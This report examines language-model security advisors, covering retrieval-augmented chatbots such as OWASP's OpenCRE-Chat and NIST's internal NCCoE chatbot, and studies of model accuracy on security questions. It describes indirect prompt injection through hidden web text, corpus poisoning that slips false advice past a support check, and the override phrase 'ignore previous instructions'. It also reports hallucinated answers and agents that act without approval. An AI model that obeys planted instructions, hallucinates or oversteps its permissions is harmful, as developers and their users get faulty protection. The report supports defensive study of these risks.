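# Language models as advisors on AI security: errors, manipulation and misplaced trust

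## How a security advisor built on a language model works and can fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and companies build the same models into products that answer customers, sort job applications or write code. These products need protection against misuse, and their developers often ask another language model for guidance on security. In this report, "advisor" means the model they ask, together with any documents it looks up.

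Suppose a developer at an online shop is building a customer-service bot that reads receipts and letters customers upload. She has heard that a document can carry hidden text meant to take control of the bot, so she asks a chatbot for advice on protecting against malicious documents. The chatbot searches a collection of security guides, or the open web, picks out passages that match her question and writes an answer from them. The chatbot may have the same weakness she is asking about, because it also reads documents written by other people, and she will probably never open those documents herself.

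### How an answer comes about

A company first trains the model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. The company then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The security knowledge the model gains from this training stops at the date when the company collected the text, which contained both sound and unsound advice. Temple University warns students in its guide to AI chatbots that chatbots do not distinguish between true and untrue statements.

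The operator, the organisation that runs the advisor, then writes standing instructions called the system prompt. These might tell the model to discuss only application security and to cite its sources. The model receives the system prompt at the start of every conversation, before the user's question, and the user normally does not see it.

Many advisors also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching passages related to the question and giving them to the model along with it. *AI Security Overview*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, divides the process into five stages. First, the operator gathers source documents, together called the corpus. Software then cuts them into short passages, computes an embedding for each (a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning near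 one another), and stores the result in an index. When a question arrives, the software looks up the passages that match it best, inserts them into the model's input, and the model writes its answer. OWASP calls retrieval "a second, mostly invisible input channel" because the user sees only the question, while the model also receives the passages the search selected.

The model receives the operator's instructions, the question and the passages as one stream of text. Software splits the stream into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model repeatedly computes a likely next token. Headings and markers can show where each part starts and stops, and training can make a model give more weight to the operator's part, but neither enforces the separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,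 David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never executes the form's contents. A language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions for a similar fix to enforce, and David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

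Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the mixing of commands and data in language models with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so whistling into a phone could operate the switch. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which language models don't have.

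### Errors, injections and poisoned documents

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources, and it can occur without an attacker. A developer might ask which setting hides a web server's version number and get a well-formed name for a setting that the server does not have. She would find out as soon as she tried it, but a false claim about what a setting protects against could go unnoticed for years. In a guide for students, Virginia Commonwealth University Libraries cautions that chatbots' factual answers generally sound just as plausible when they are wrong. Asking for references helps somewhat, but only if the developer opens them, because chatbots sometimes cite real sources that do not contain the claim and sometimes cite sources that do not exist.

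Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. A harmless example is a customer who gets a shop's bot to write a poem about the sea when the shop has instructed it to discuss only orders. Direct injection matters less for advisors, because a developer with an honest question has no reason to attack her own advisor.

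In the indirect form, the instruction sits in a document or web page that the model reads. David C gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model treats the text as an instruction. A security advisor could read a web page about file uploads that includes a line, in white letters on a white background, telling AI systems to end every answer with a pancake recipe. The developer asks about uploads and gets sensible advice followed by the recipe. She would notice the recipe, but she would be much less likely to notice the manipulation if the hidden line made the advisor recommend switching off a security check.

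Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents in the corpus so that the model gives the answer an attacker wants. The planted text does not have to contain an instruction. If someone edits a company wiki to say that the canteen closes at two, when it closes at three, a chatbot that retrieves the page and works as designed will report two o'clock. This answer would pass a support check, which tests whether the retrieved passages back an answer but not whether the passages are true. An attack can be both corpus poisoning and prompt injection, such as when someone adds a document with a hidden instruction to the corpus.

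In either attack, the attacker only has to get text into something the advisor searches and doesn't need access to the advisor itself. OWASP also describes less obvious routes. An attacker can forge a passage's date or source so that the model gives it more weight, or write directly to the index without changing any source document. An attacker can also force the retrieval step to fail, in which case some systems fall back on the model's memory. That fallback can also happen by accident, and the person who asked may see no difference in the answer. OWASP warns that unless the system records which passages went into each answer, nobody can establish afterwards whether a poisoned or outdated document influenced it.

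### Advisors already on offer

OWASP's *AI Exchange* contains 383 pages of guidance on securing AI systems, and its contributors helped shape an international standard and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. Few developers with a single question will read all the guidance, so OWASP also offers it through a chatbot, OpenCRE-Chat. The chatbot is attached to OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration), a catalogue that links matching requirements across many security standards. In its programme for a Lisbon conference, OWASP (2024) presented the chatbot, a collaboration with Google, as the first in the world to specialise in security, and promised more reliable answers with a reference to the relevant standard.

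The *OpenCRE* chapter of OWASP's Developer Guide recommends the catalogue's chatbot to developers for immediate answers to security questions. The chapter's sample question is about how the Developer Guide is useful, which hardly tests security knowledge. The chatbot replies that the guide is a valuable resource, and the chapter calls this an "agreeable answer".

OWASP's *OpenCRE* gets its specialisation from its corpus of security standards. According to the project's code page, whoever runs the software chooses a general-purpose chat model with a line of configuration (the example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and can add their own security standards. OWASP says the model answers primarily from the standards it retrieves and adds what it learned from the internet during training. A well-kept corpus makes the model less likely to answer from memory but does not prevent it.

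Who can put text into such a corpus matters for the attacks described above. Spyros G (2023), in *Get your project into OpenCRE today*, invited other OWASP projects to add their content to the chatbot, which was then drawing 20,000 page views a day. A project could place links in its own files and ask the OpenCRE team to process them; in the example given, software then re-read the files regularly and updated the catalogue. The team preferred to begin with OWASP's mature projects, to keep the information accurate. That is a sensible precaution when admitting projects, but the catalogue still depends on how well each accepted project controls who may edit its files, as any corpus with many contributors does. None of this is evidence that anyone has tampered with OpenCRE-Chat.

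OWASP offers two more tools on the AI Exchange, one that answers questions from the Exchange's content and one that asks developers about their system and works out which threats apply. The NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has built a chatbot for its own guidance. Outsiders have also built tools, mostly chatbots about OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. *OWASP LLM Advisor*, an entry in the software directory There's AI For That, describes a customised version of ChatGPT that explains the list and advises on protection against prompt injection. The entry expands LLM as "Language Learning Models" instead of "large language models". *Chatbot with OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Applications* (nahumsa, 2024) provides the code for another chatbot, with the last recorded change in October 2024. These listings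 show that the tools exist, but not how many developers rely on them or how good the answers are.

### What OWASP's risk list can and cannot show

The list has changed since those chatbots appeared. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, and misinformation has risen from ninth to seventh. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition keeps all ten categories but moves eight of them. An advisor that still uses the 2025 edition will therefore cite a genuine OWASP document but give the wrong rank for most categories, even if it hasn't hallucinated and no one has planted false information.

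OWASP uses the term "misinformation" for more than hallucination. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the definition as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an AI agent's action. Advice that names one good measure but omits the most important one would fit this definition.

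For the first time, OWASP checked its experts' vote against a record of incidents. The figures come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top by incidents, the widest gap on the list.

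OWASP explains the low injection count by saying that teams work hard to stop the attack, so fewer successful cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed. Invicti goes further and concludes that the defences are working, which the data do not establish. The misinformation figure is also limited as evidence about advisors, because it covers every kind of application and a developer who followed bad advice in a chat window has little reason to report it to a vulnerability database.

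### From a wrong answer to harm

A wrong answer from the advisor does damage only if the developer accepts it and no later check catches the mistake. Suppose the advisor tells the shop's developer that a filter for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" will stop malicious documents. David C warns against relying on such filters, since an attacker can reword the text in endless ways. If the developer doubts the answer and looks further, the answer does no harm. If she accepts it, she may install the filter, think the problem is solved and connect the bot to the refund system. Even then, a colleague may object in review, or a tester may get a reworded document past the filter.

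Written as probabilities, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

P(harm) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong) × P(missed | wrong and accepted)

Harm here means that a faulty mitigation (a measure meant to remove or reduce a risk) goes into use. No one loses money or data until an attacker finds the gap it leaves.

Some invented figures show why all three factors matter. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong, developers accept 10 of those, and reviewers miss 3 of the accepted ones, then three faulty mitigations go into use. A better model might give only 10 wrong answers. But if developers trust it enough to accept all 10, and reviewers become less careful and miss 6, then six faulty mitigations go into use, twice as many as before. An accuracy test measures only the first factor, so it can't establish the rate of harm by itself.

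The factors also influence one another. Temple University advises care with questions "where you don't have the expertise to judge the accuracy of the response", yet people usually ask because they lack that expertise. The developer who most needs the advisor is therefore poorly placed to reject a bad answer. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a falsehood that looks like standard practice, which the developer is more likely to accept and a reviewer is less likely to spot. A hallucination may also look like standard practice, but only by chance. A review adds little if the reviewer puts the same question to the same advisor, because if its corpus is poisoned, it will probably give both people the same answer.

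### Advice and action

In this chain, a person decides whether to act on the model's answer, but many systems now leave out that step. OWASP calls a system agentic when a model's output can set off actions without a human approving each one. It treats this as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to software that plans and acts in a loop with no human involvement. Coding assistants, the language models built into programming tools, can either advise or act. An assistant is giving advice when it proposes a change and waits for approval, but if it runs a command on the developer's machine without asking, she has no chance to refuse.

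In a mild example from Invicti, an assistant that reports faults in a codebase hallucinates a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could change production systems, the same mistake could do lasting damage. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have. It has responded by moving excessive agency from sixth place to third on its list of risks, and since December 2025 it has kept a separate list for agents. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the original list, argued that designers should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

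The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. OWASP points out that a chatbot that can only display text may still leak confidential documents, for instance through a link in its answer. Even so, experiments on the two kinds of system measure different things. When a planted instruction makes a coding assistant run a command, the result shows what the assistant will do with its permissions. Researchers would need an experiment with developers to learn whether a developer would have followed the same instruction if it had come as advice.

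## NIST's chatbot for its own cybersecurity guidance

The NCCoE's chatbot uses NIST's publications to answer questions, and its design gives it no way to run commands or change files. In *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot*, Booth, Grayson and colleagues (2025) describe how it worked in April 2025, what precautions they took and how they evaluated it. Nine of the eleven authors worked for the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and two for NIST. NIST released the paper in June 2025 as a draft for public comment, IR 8579, and re-issued it with changes at the end of July.

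The NCCoE's guides contain long, detailed instructions, and the team wanted to help staff find and summarise the parts they needed. They ruled out commercial models because of the cost and because providers may store users' questions. Instead, they ran an openly available model on a machine in the NCCoE's laboratory. They present the draft as a record of one prototype, not as instructions for building another.

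### One question from start to finish

The draft prints one question and the chatbot's answer. The question is about the steps for running active scans according to NIST SP 1800-30C, a guide to securing the systems that healthcare providers use to monitor patients remotely. An active scan sends traffic to the devices on a network to identify them and find their weaknesses.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each guide into pages and stores each page's text with its file name, web address and page number. It then cuts the text into passages with a maximum size of 512 (presumably tokens), and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers. Longer lists can capture finer differences in meaning but slow down the search, and Booth and colleagues considered 768 a good compromise for their hardware.

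When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into another list of 768 numbers. The database then returns the three stored passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Together these hold at most 1,536 tokens, or a little over a thousand words, so the chatbot will do poorly on questions that draw on many guides at once. Booth and colleagues call three the optimal number for their purposes but describe no test of it. IDA, a US research institute that works on defence policy, ran such a test on a RAG system for the 2024 defence authorisation act. Its analysts asked eight questions and compared the answers as they varied the number and size of the retrieved passages.

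Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, then writes the answer. The team tried the version with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), found it too slow on their four graphics processors and settled for the one with 70 billion. The model reads the passages one at a time. With q for the question, p₁ to p₃ for the passages in order of closeness, and a₁ to a₃ for the successive versions of the answer, the process is:

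a₁ = model(q, p₁)

a₂ = model(q, p₂, a₁)

a₃ = model(q, p₃, a₂)

The model first answers from the closest passage alone. It then receives the second passage along with its first answer, revises the answer if the new passage warrants it, and does the same with the third. The user sees only the final answer. The model never has all three passages at once, so when it reads the third, it has only the answer it drew from the first two. A false third passage can therefore lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

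The answer to the scanning question lists six steps through the scanner's menus and cites page 39 of the guide, with a link. The software can cite single pages because it stored each one separately. The design suggests that it copies the page number from the stored record. This would prevent it from citing a document that does not exist, but the cited page might still not support the answer. The link in the printed example appears to lead to a development copy of the NCCoE's website, so a reader outside the centre might have to look for the guide elsewhere.

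When the chatbot fails to answer, Booth and colleagues mostly blame retrieval. The model is instructed to use only the three retrieved passages, so if it follows that instruction and they do not contain the answer, it cannot answer correctly. The team already knew that the chatbot did badly on questions about a publication's authors, because the search did not use that kind of information, and on questions whose answers appear only in images.

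### The support check

The model can reply that it found no answer in the NCCoE's documents, but it sometimes makes up an answer instead, even when the passages contain the right one. The software therefore sends each finished answer and the passages back to the same Llama model to check whether the passages support the answer. If the model finds that they don't, the software withholds the answer from the user.

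Suppose the instruction in a passage is to select "Active Scans" from a menu, but the model writes "Deep Scan", a name that appears in none of the passages. A model comparing the two texts has a good chance of catching the difference. Comparing them is easier than writing the answer, so the check should help somewhat even when the same model does both. But if Llama misreads an ambiguous sentence when writing the answer, it may misread it the same way when checking.

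Like the wrong closing time on the canteen's wiki page, a false page that the model summarises correctly will pass the check. Suppose that someone has altered one of the guides so that it tells administrators to keep the scanner's default password:

1. A user asks how to set the scanner's password, and the search returns the altered page because it matches the question closely.
2. Llama summarises the page accurately and advises keeping the default password.
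3. The support check compares this advice with the page. The page does support it, so the correct verdict is yes.
4. The user receives the advice with a page number. If she opens the page, she finds the same advice there.

If Llama had ignored the page and used its training to recommend a new password, the check should have withheld that answer because no passage supported it. The table shows what a support check does if it never makes a mistake.

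| | Passages support the answer | Passages do not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is true | User sees it | Software withholds it |
| Answer is false | User sees it | Software withholds it |

The two rows are identical because the check never compares the passages with anything outside the collection. A better model would sort answers into the two columns with fewer mistakes, but the rows would still be identical.

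Booth and colleagues write that they sanitise and filter input and output to make a successful prompt injection less likely, in the same way as they deal with hallucinations. This should stop some injections. If a user talks the chatbot into writing a poem about the sea, no passage in a cybersecurity guide will support the poem, so the software will withhold it. But if an attacker plants both an instruction and the false advice it calls for, the planted text will support that advice. The check also gives the model the planted text a second time, and an attacker could write that text to influence the verdict as well as the answer.

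The draft contains no tests of the filter against attacks and no figures for how often it lets unsupported answers through or withholds good ones. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a hallucinated answer may still reach the user, and list stronger safeguards and "rigorous validation" of them among their future work.

### Keeping false pages out of the collection

The chatbot searches only NIST publications, which protects it against poisoning more than the support check does. An attacker would have to get false text past NIST's authors and reviewers, or break into a system that holds the files or the database. That is much harder than putting up a web page or editing a wiki, which other advisors may use as sources. Researchers have measured the effects of planted examples in a model's reference collection, but none of these experiments involved the NCCoE's chatbot.

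The other precautions address different risks and would not stop a false page from misleading users. Only trusted users on the NCCoE's internal network can reach the chatbot, which makes it hard for outsiders to type injections into it or probe it for weaknesses. Running the model locally keeps staff's questions away from commercial providers, and downloading it directly from Meta makes it less likely that someone has tampered with it on the way.

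Booth and colleagues name data poisoning as a threat. They recommend strong authentication, continuous monitoring for unusual activity and regular updates to the model and its sources. But when they wrote, they were still considering whether to log more security events, and they listed continuous monitoring of the logs as possible future work.

A page can also go out of date, as the 2025 edition of OWASP's risk list has. The source file for the scanning answer dates from February 2022. If the scanner's manufacturer has since moved the menus, the chatbot will give outdated steps that have a correct citation and pass the support check.

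### Grading a hundred answers

To evaluate the chatbot's answers, the team needed questions with known answers. They had a language model generate a large set of question-and-answer pairs, then selected about 100 and revised them by hand. Most of the generated pairs were poor, mainly because the questions were too vague. For example, "What are the benefits of the solution?" could refer to almost any guide.

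The chatbot answered the 100 questions, and an evaluation tool called Ragas used a language model to grade the answers against the reference answers. People graded only "a very small subset", whose size the June version does not give. On that subset, the Pearson correlation between the human and automatic grades was 0.7872. This measure runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets of grades, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

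A correlation of 0.79 would be encouraging in a large sample, but Booth and colleagues say they would need many more human grades to draw a statistically sound conclusion. With 10 human-graded answers, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.95, and with 20 from about 0.53 to 0.91. Reporting the correlation to four decimal places suggests far more precision than a very small sample can provide.

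Correlation also fails to reveal a grader that is consistently too generous. Suppose people grade three answers 0, 0.5 and 1, and the automatic grader gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the grader has given 0.2 to a worthless answer. In practice, Ragas frequently gave empty responses a score of 0.2. If 10 of 100 answers were empty, these scores would raise the average by 0.02. The effect is small, but it would favour a chatbot that often returned nothing, and it shows that Ragas could misjudge even the easiest case. Booth and colleagues concluded that automatic grading is useful during development but cannot yet replace rigorous human assessment.

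The June version reports how well two ways of grading agreed on a few answers, but not the average grade or the share of answers that were right, so it gives no value for P(wrong), the first factor in the chain from a wrong answer to harm. The test may also have been easier than daily use, because a model that writes questions from a guide tends to reuse the guide's wording, which helps the search, while a member of staff may describe the same problem in other words. Booth and colleagues plan to add typing errors and small changes of wording to see how much the answers vary.

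The reference answers probably came from the guides. If so, the evaluation, like the support check, can't detect errors in the guides themselves. An answer that repeated a false page would match its reference answer and receive a high grade.

### The comparison with commercial chatbots

Booth and colleagues also put the question about active scans to two commercial services, Meta AI and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The NCCoE's chatbot named the menus to open and the scans to start. Meta AI recommended configuring a scanning system, linking a scanner such as Nessus to it and repeating the scans regularly. ChatGPT listed nine general stages, from preparation to continuous monitoring. Both commercial services presented their steps as following the guide. Their answers would be reasonable advice on scanning a network, but neither describes the guide's procedure.

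The NCCoE's answer is clearly the best of the three, but it has flaws. One step refers to an "HDD Asset Scan", called "HDO Asset Scan" elsewhere in the answer, and then tells the user to click without saying on what. The missing object may be an icon in the original guide, since the software extracts only text. "HDD" may be the model's mistake, missed by the support check, or a typing error by the authors. Meta AI's answer in the same table contains the misspelling "impreovement", which suggests that someone retyped the answers by hand.

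One question is enough to illustrate what retrieval can do but not to measure it. The NCCoE's chatbot was also well suited to this question, which was about a particular document in the chatbot's collection. Meta AI's answer contains reference numbers, so it had probably searched the web without finding the right page. The draft does not state which versions of the commercial models the team used or whether ChatGPT could search. A fairer test would give every model the same guide, or run the same Llama model with and without retrieval on many questions.

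NIST was apparently not satisfied with the comparison either. Its notice of 31 July, *Development of an Internal-Use NCCoE Chatbot* (2025), says the revision was meant to better show what a RAG-based tool can do that a generic language model cannot. The notice gives no details of the new demonstration and mentions no change to the support check or the evaluation. NIST also extended the comment deadline from 4 August to 11 September.

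### Expert staff and a wider audience

Booth and colleagues call the risk from misleading or fabricated answers "minimal" for an internal audience. They assume that NIST researchers will recognise problems in an answer, especially when it cites the relevant section, but they did not measure how often researchers accept wrong answers, P(accepted | wrong).

The assumption is reasonable for a researcher who asks about a guide she helped to write. But the chatbot is most useful for guides that its users do not know well, and an expert on cryptography may know little about scanning hospital networks. Experiments can test whether people notice such errors, and researchers have run some with developers who used a tampered coding assistant. The NCCoE's plans mention a possible user study, but it would examine how easy the chatbot is to use.

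Booth and colleagues are more cautious about other audiences. They warn that such tools can mislead people, "especially when expanding access to a larger audience", and they plan further testing before any public release. One idea is to measure how far a question lies from the collection's main topics and show a disclaimer if it is too far. This could warn users about questions the guides barely cover, but a false page on a central topic would not trigger the disclaimer.

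A public chatbot also has users who cannot be expected to check its answers. MITRE (2024), in a paper on the risks of such chatbots, notes that Air Canada had to refund a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. A mistake by a government security chatbot could do wider harm, because many organisations could copy the same faulty setting before anyone noticed.

From the start, NIST has wanted the project to be useful beyond its own staff. In the original June announcement, NIST (2025) said one aim was to help organisations implement security measures more effectively. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), held in January, say the centre wants its work to be navigable by everyone, "but first, for ourselves". They also show a new component that turns a question into a structured request and searches information about the documents as well as their text, which should help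 with the questions about authors that the first version answered badly.

There is no sign of a final version of the draft or of a public chatbot. A NIST (2026) publication list, updated in March, still gives IR 8579 as an initial public draft. In mid-2026, the NCCoE's project page described the chatbot as an internal tool that the centre was working to implement. In September, NIST's (2025) announcement still invited comments, a year after the deadline. O'Reilly and Rigopoulos (2026) leave the chatbot out of their list of major AI accomplishments in *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report for NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Program*, but the list is short, so the omission is weak evidence about whether staff use it.

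In August 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft guide for other organisations on using general-purpose AI tools to apply its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of goals for managing security risks. An organisation uploads its policies, risk register and interview notes, and the tool drafts an overview of the organisation's current or target security. The guide's sample prompts include instructions to cite sources and not to fabricate anything. NIST also advises organisations to have qualified staff review the output and to consider comparing results from several tools.

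This advice again depends on expert readers, whom many small organisations lack. Comparing tools can reveal a mistake that only one of them makes, but it is less useful if an uploaded policy is wrong, because every tool that summarises the policy accurately will repeat the error.

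## How accurate models are on security questions

NIST's evaluation did not yield an error rate for its chatbot, but other researchers have measured failure rates from 2% to 88% for models on security questions. Some of the models are old, and the researchers counted different things as failures. An answer can be false or incomplete, or it can solve a developer's problem without mentioning a security flaw in the code she pasted in. She is unlikely to notice the missing warning, because her question was answered correctly.

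### Warnings that nobody asked for

A developer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked for help with a short Python program that read web addresses from a text file, fetched each page and saved the addresses to a second file. Every saved address ended in an unwanted %0A. The harmless cause was the invisible newline character at the end of each line in the text file. The program treated it as part of the address, and web software writes it as %0A. Calling strip() on each line removes it.

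The line that fetched the pages also set verify=False, which turns off the check of the server's identity. Anyone able to intercept the connection could then read or replace the pages, and the program would keep running as normal.

In *Do LLMs consider security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave this question to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. All three models explained the `%0A` and recommended `strip()`, but none mentioned `verify=False`. The repaired line is `requests.get(a.strip(), timeout=(2, 5), verify=False)`, which still accepts any certificate. If the developer runs the program, she will see clean addresses and probably not look for other problems.

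To find out how common such answers are, the researchers searched nine years of Stack Overflow posts for Python and JavaScript questions that did not mention security. They ran CodeQL, a program that looks for insecure patterns in code, on these questions and chose 300 with a flaw. Another user had pointed out the flaw in a reply to half of them. The researchers rewrote the code in the other half, where nobody had, for instance by renaming variables and inserting lines that do nothing, to make a model less likely to recognise a post from its training data. Three of the researchers then read all 900 answers and recorded which contained a warning.

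| Questions | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user had pointed out the flaw; original code | 42 of 150 (28%) | 33 of 150 (22%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Nobody had pointed out the flaw; rewritten code | 19 of 150 (13%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |

Of the 900 answers, 197 (22%) contained a warning. Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the original posts because they had seen them in training, along with the users' warnings. That is plausible, but the two sets differ in other ways. Flaws that people noticed may be easier to spot. Renaming also removes clues, since "password" is a much more informative variable name than "VAR_0". The lower rates may therefore underestimate how often the models would warn about flaws in new code with ordinary names.

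The models warned most often about secrets in the wrong place, such as passwords written into the code (30%) or sensitive information in log files (31%). They almost never warned about path traversal, in which someone gives a program a file name that leads outside the folder it should stay in. A password in the code is visible on a single line, but a reader can recognise path traversal only by following the file name from the user to where the program opens the file.

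When the models did warn of a flaw, they explained it more fully than Stack Overflow users had. GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave the cause in 95% of their warnings and Claude 3 in 91%, compared with 82% for the users, who often left only a one-line comment. The models also described possible attacks and fixes more often. Because the study used posts on which a user had already warned, it can't show whether people or models warn more often.

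Llama 3 included a fix in 37 of its warnings on the original posts (88%) and 17 of its warnings on the rewritten ones (89%). A developer would therefore have received both a warning and a fix on 54 of the 300 questions, or 18%. The researchers did not test whether the fixes worked.

GPT-4 warned about more flaws when the prompt mentioned security. The researchers took 50 questions on which all three models had failed to warn, 25 of them original posts and 25 rewritten, and added the words "Address security vulnerabilities". GPT-4 then warned on 19 of the original posts but only 6 of the rewritten ones. When they instead added CodeQL's description of the flaw, GPT-4 dealt with it on 24 of the original posts and 20 of the rewritten ones. So on most of the original posts, GPT-4 could recognise the flaw but had not mentioned it. On most of the rewritten ones, it apparently had not recognised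 the flaw, and it did much better once CodeQL had found it. In 4 of the 50 answers with added text, GPT-4 dealt with the security problem but ignored the developer's question.

Developers often do not ask about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which no participant put a security requirement in the first prompt, although participants could name security concerns when the researchers asked. A test of unprompted warnings is therefore close to ordinary use. But the three models that Sajadi and colleagues tested all came out by spring 2024, so their warning rates are a poor guide to what a model would do at the end of 2026.

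### Answers to direct questions

A developer who asks about security directly doesn't need the model to volunteer warnings. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected security questions, mostly from the help pages of public agencies, banks and software companies, and graded 1,244 answers by hand. GPT-4 wrote 900 of the answers. Llama and Gemini wrote the rest, all to questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, so only GPT-4's results give a fair error rate.

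GPT-4's answers were fully accurate in 73% of cases and fully thorough in 68%. Only 415 of the 900 answers (46%) were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct. GPT-4 did worse on questions about particular products, where the most common fault across the three models was giving menu steps that did not match the real menus. All three models also recommended changing passwords regularly, which NIST's guidelines no longer support. GPT-4 and Gemini recommended virtual private networks (VPNs) against phishing, but a VPN encrypts a connection and does not stop anyone from typing a password into a fake website.

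Omissions can do as much damage as false statements. When Prakash and colleagues asked models what to do if someone else has learned the master password of a password manager, the models consistently failed to recommend cutting off the intruder's access and changing every stored password. A user who followed all their advice could still leave her bank account open to the intruder.

Newer models do much better. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 questions that people had typed into a chatbot, on topics from online harassment to network security, and put each to five models ten times. An average score of at least 7 out of 10 counted as good. GPT 5.5 reached it on 98% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94% and Claude 4.7 on 91%. The openly available models did worse, with Qwen 3 reaching it on 77% and Llama 4 on 47%. In one answer, Llama 4 misinterpreted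 "dox" (to publish someone's private details) as the antibiotic doxycycline.

The jump from 46% to 98% exaggerates the progress, because the standards differ. Prakash and colleagues counted only faultless answers, while a 7 in the newer study means "good but improvable". Language models also drafted the newer study's checklists and graded the answers. Two researchers reviewed every checklist. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest marks, so Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of three graders.

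A model with a good average score can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues asked Claude 4.7 whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, makes a site safe. In one answer it said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9. When asked about Linux file permissions, Gemini 3.1 recommended stricter settings for private data in one answer and kept the looser defaults in another. A developer who asks only once can't know that the next answer would have been stricter. Asking again is only a partial remedy, since the model with the most consistent answers, Llama 4, also had the lowest scores of the five tested.

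*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions based on Reddit posts, with a marking scheme written by experts for each question. The models scored 82% on average. Newer versions were mostly no better than older ones of the same size, with changes between −3 and +2 percentage points, although Qwen gained 16.

Answers earn points for avoiding false statements as well as for making correct ones, so a score of 82% does not mean that 82% of the advice was right. One question is about bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor. The factual part of the scheme gives 13 points for three correct statements and 8 for avoiding two false ones, so an answer that left out bridges entirely would get 8 out of 21, or 38%. Meiklejohn and colleagues count any score under 65% as failing. They write that one in ten answers failed, but their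 own figure of 14% is closer to one in seven. The failure rate ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

One of the hardest questions was about copying a file into an encrypted vault and deleting it securely. The models averaged 53% on it. They correctly explained what a vault is good for but didn't mention that copying a file into it leaves the original on the disk. A user who trusts the vault would still have an unprotected copy of the file she wanted to hide.

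Neither 2026 study had people answer the questions it put to the models, so the studies do not show whether a developer would do better to ask a colleague or a forum. Kim and colleagues point out that forum users can correct one another, while nobody else sees a private chat. But Meiklejohn and colleagues' experts rarely used Reddit advice in their marking schemes because they found it of limited use and accuracy. It is also unclear how the models compare with web search. Kim and colleagues left search on for the commercial models and did not repeat the test without it, so some of those models' lead may come from what they looked up.

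### Choosing the secure version

Most of these questions come from people protecting their own accounts and devices. The TOSSS benchmark (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, *TOSSS*, 2026) is closer to software developers' work. It uses functions from real programs that had vulnerabilities listed in CVE, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each model is shown the same function before and after the repair and has to choose between the two versions. In one pair, the function copies a network address from one place in memory to another. The repaired version first checks that there is an address to copy. Without that check, an attacker could make the program crash.

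Each of the 14 models judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. The score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the secure version. Someone who tossed a coin would score about 0.5, so that is the zero point for skill. If a model recognises the secure version in a share k of the pairs and guesses in the rest, its expected score s is:

s = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2s − 1

The scores ran from 0.48 to 0.89. If a model either recognises the secure version or guesses at random, a score of 0.89 means that it recognised the secure version in 78% of the pairs and guessed in the other 22%. The average on C and C++ was 0.756 when the prompt did not mention security, which means the models recognised the secure version in about 51% of the pairs. The lowest score, 0.48 for Mistral Large, is within the range expected from guessing, so it isn't evidence of a preference for vulnerable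 code. In 500 coin tosses, the proportion of heads falls between 0.456 and 0.544 about 95% of the time.

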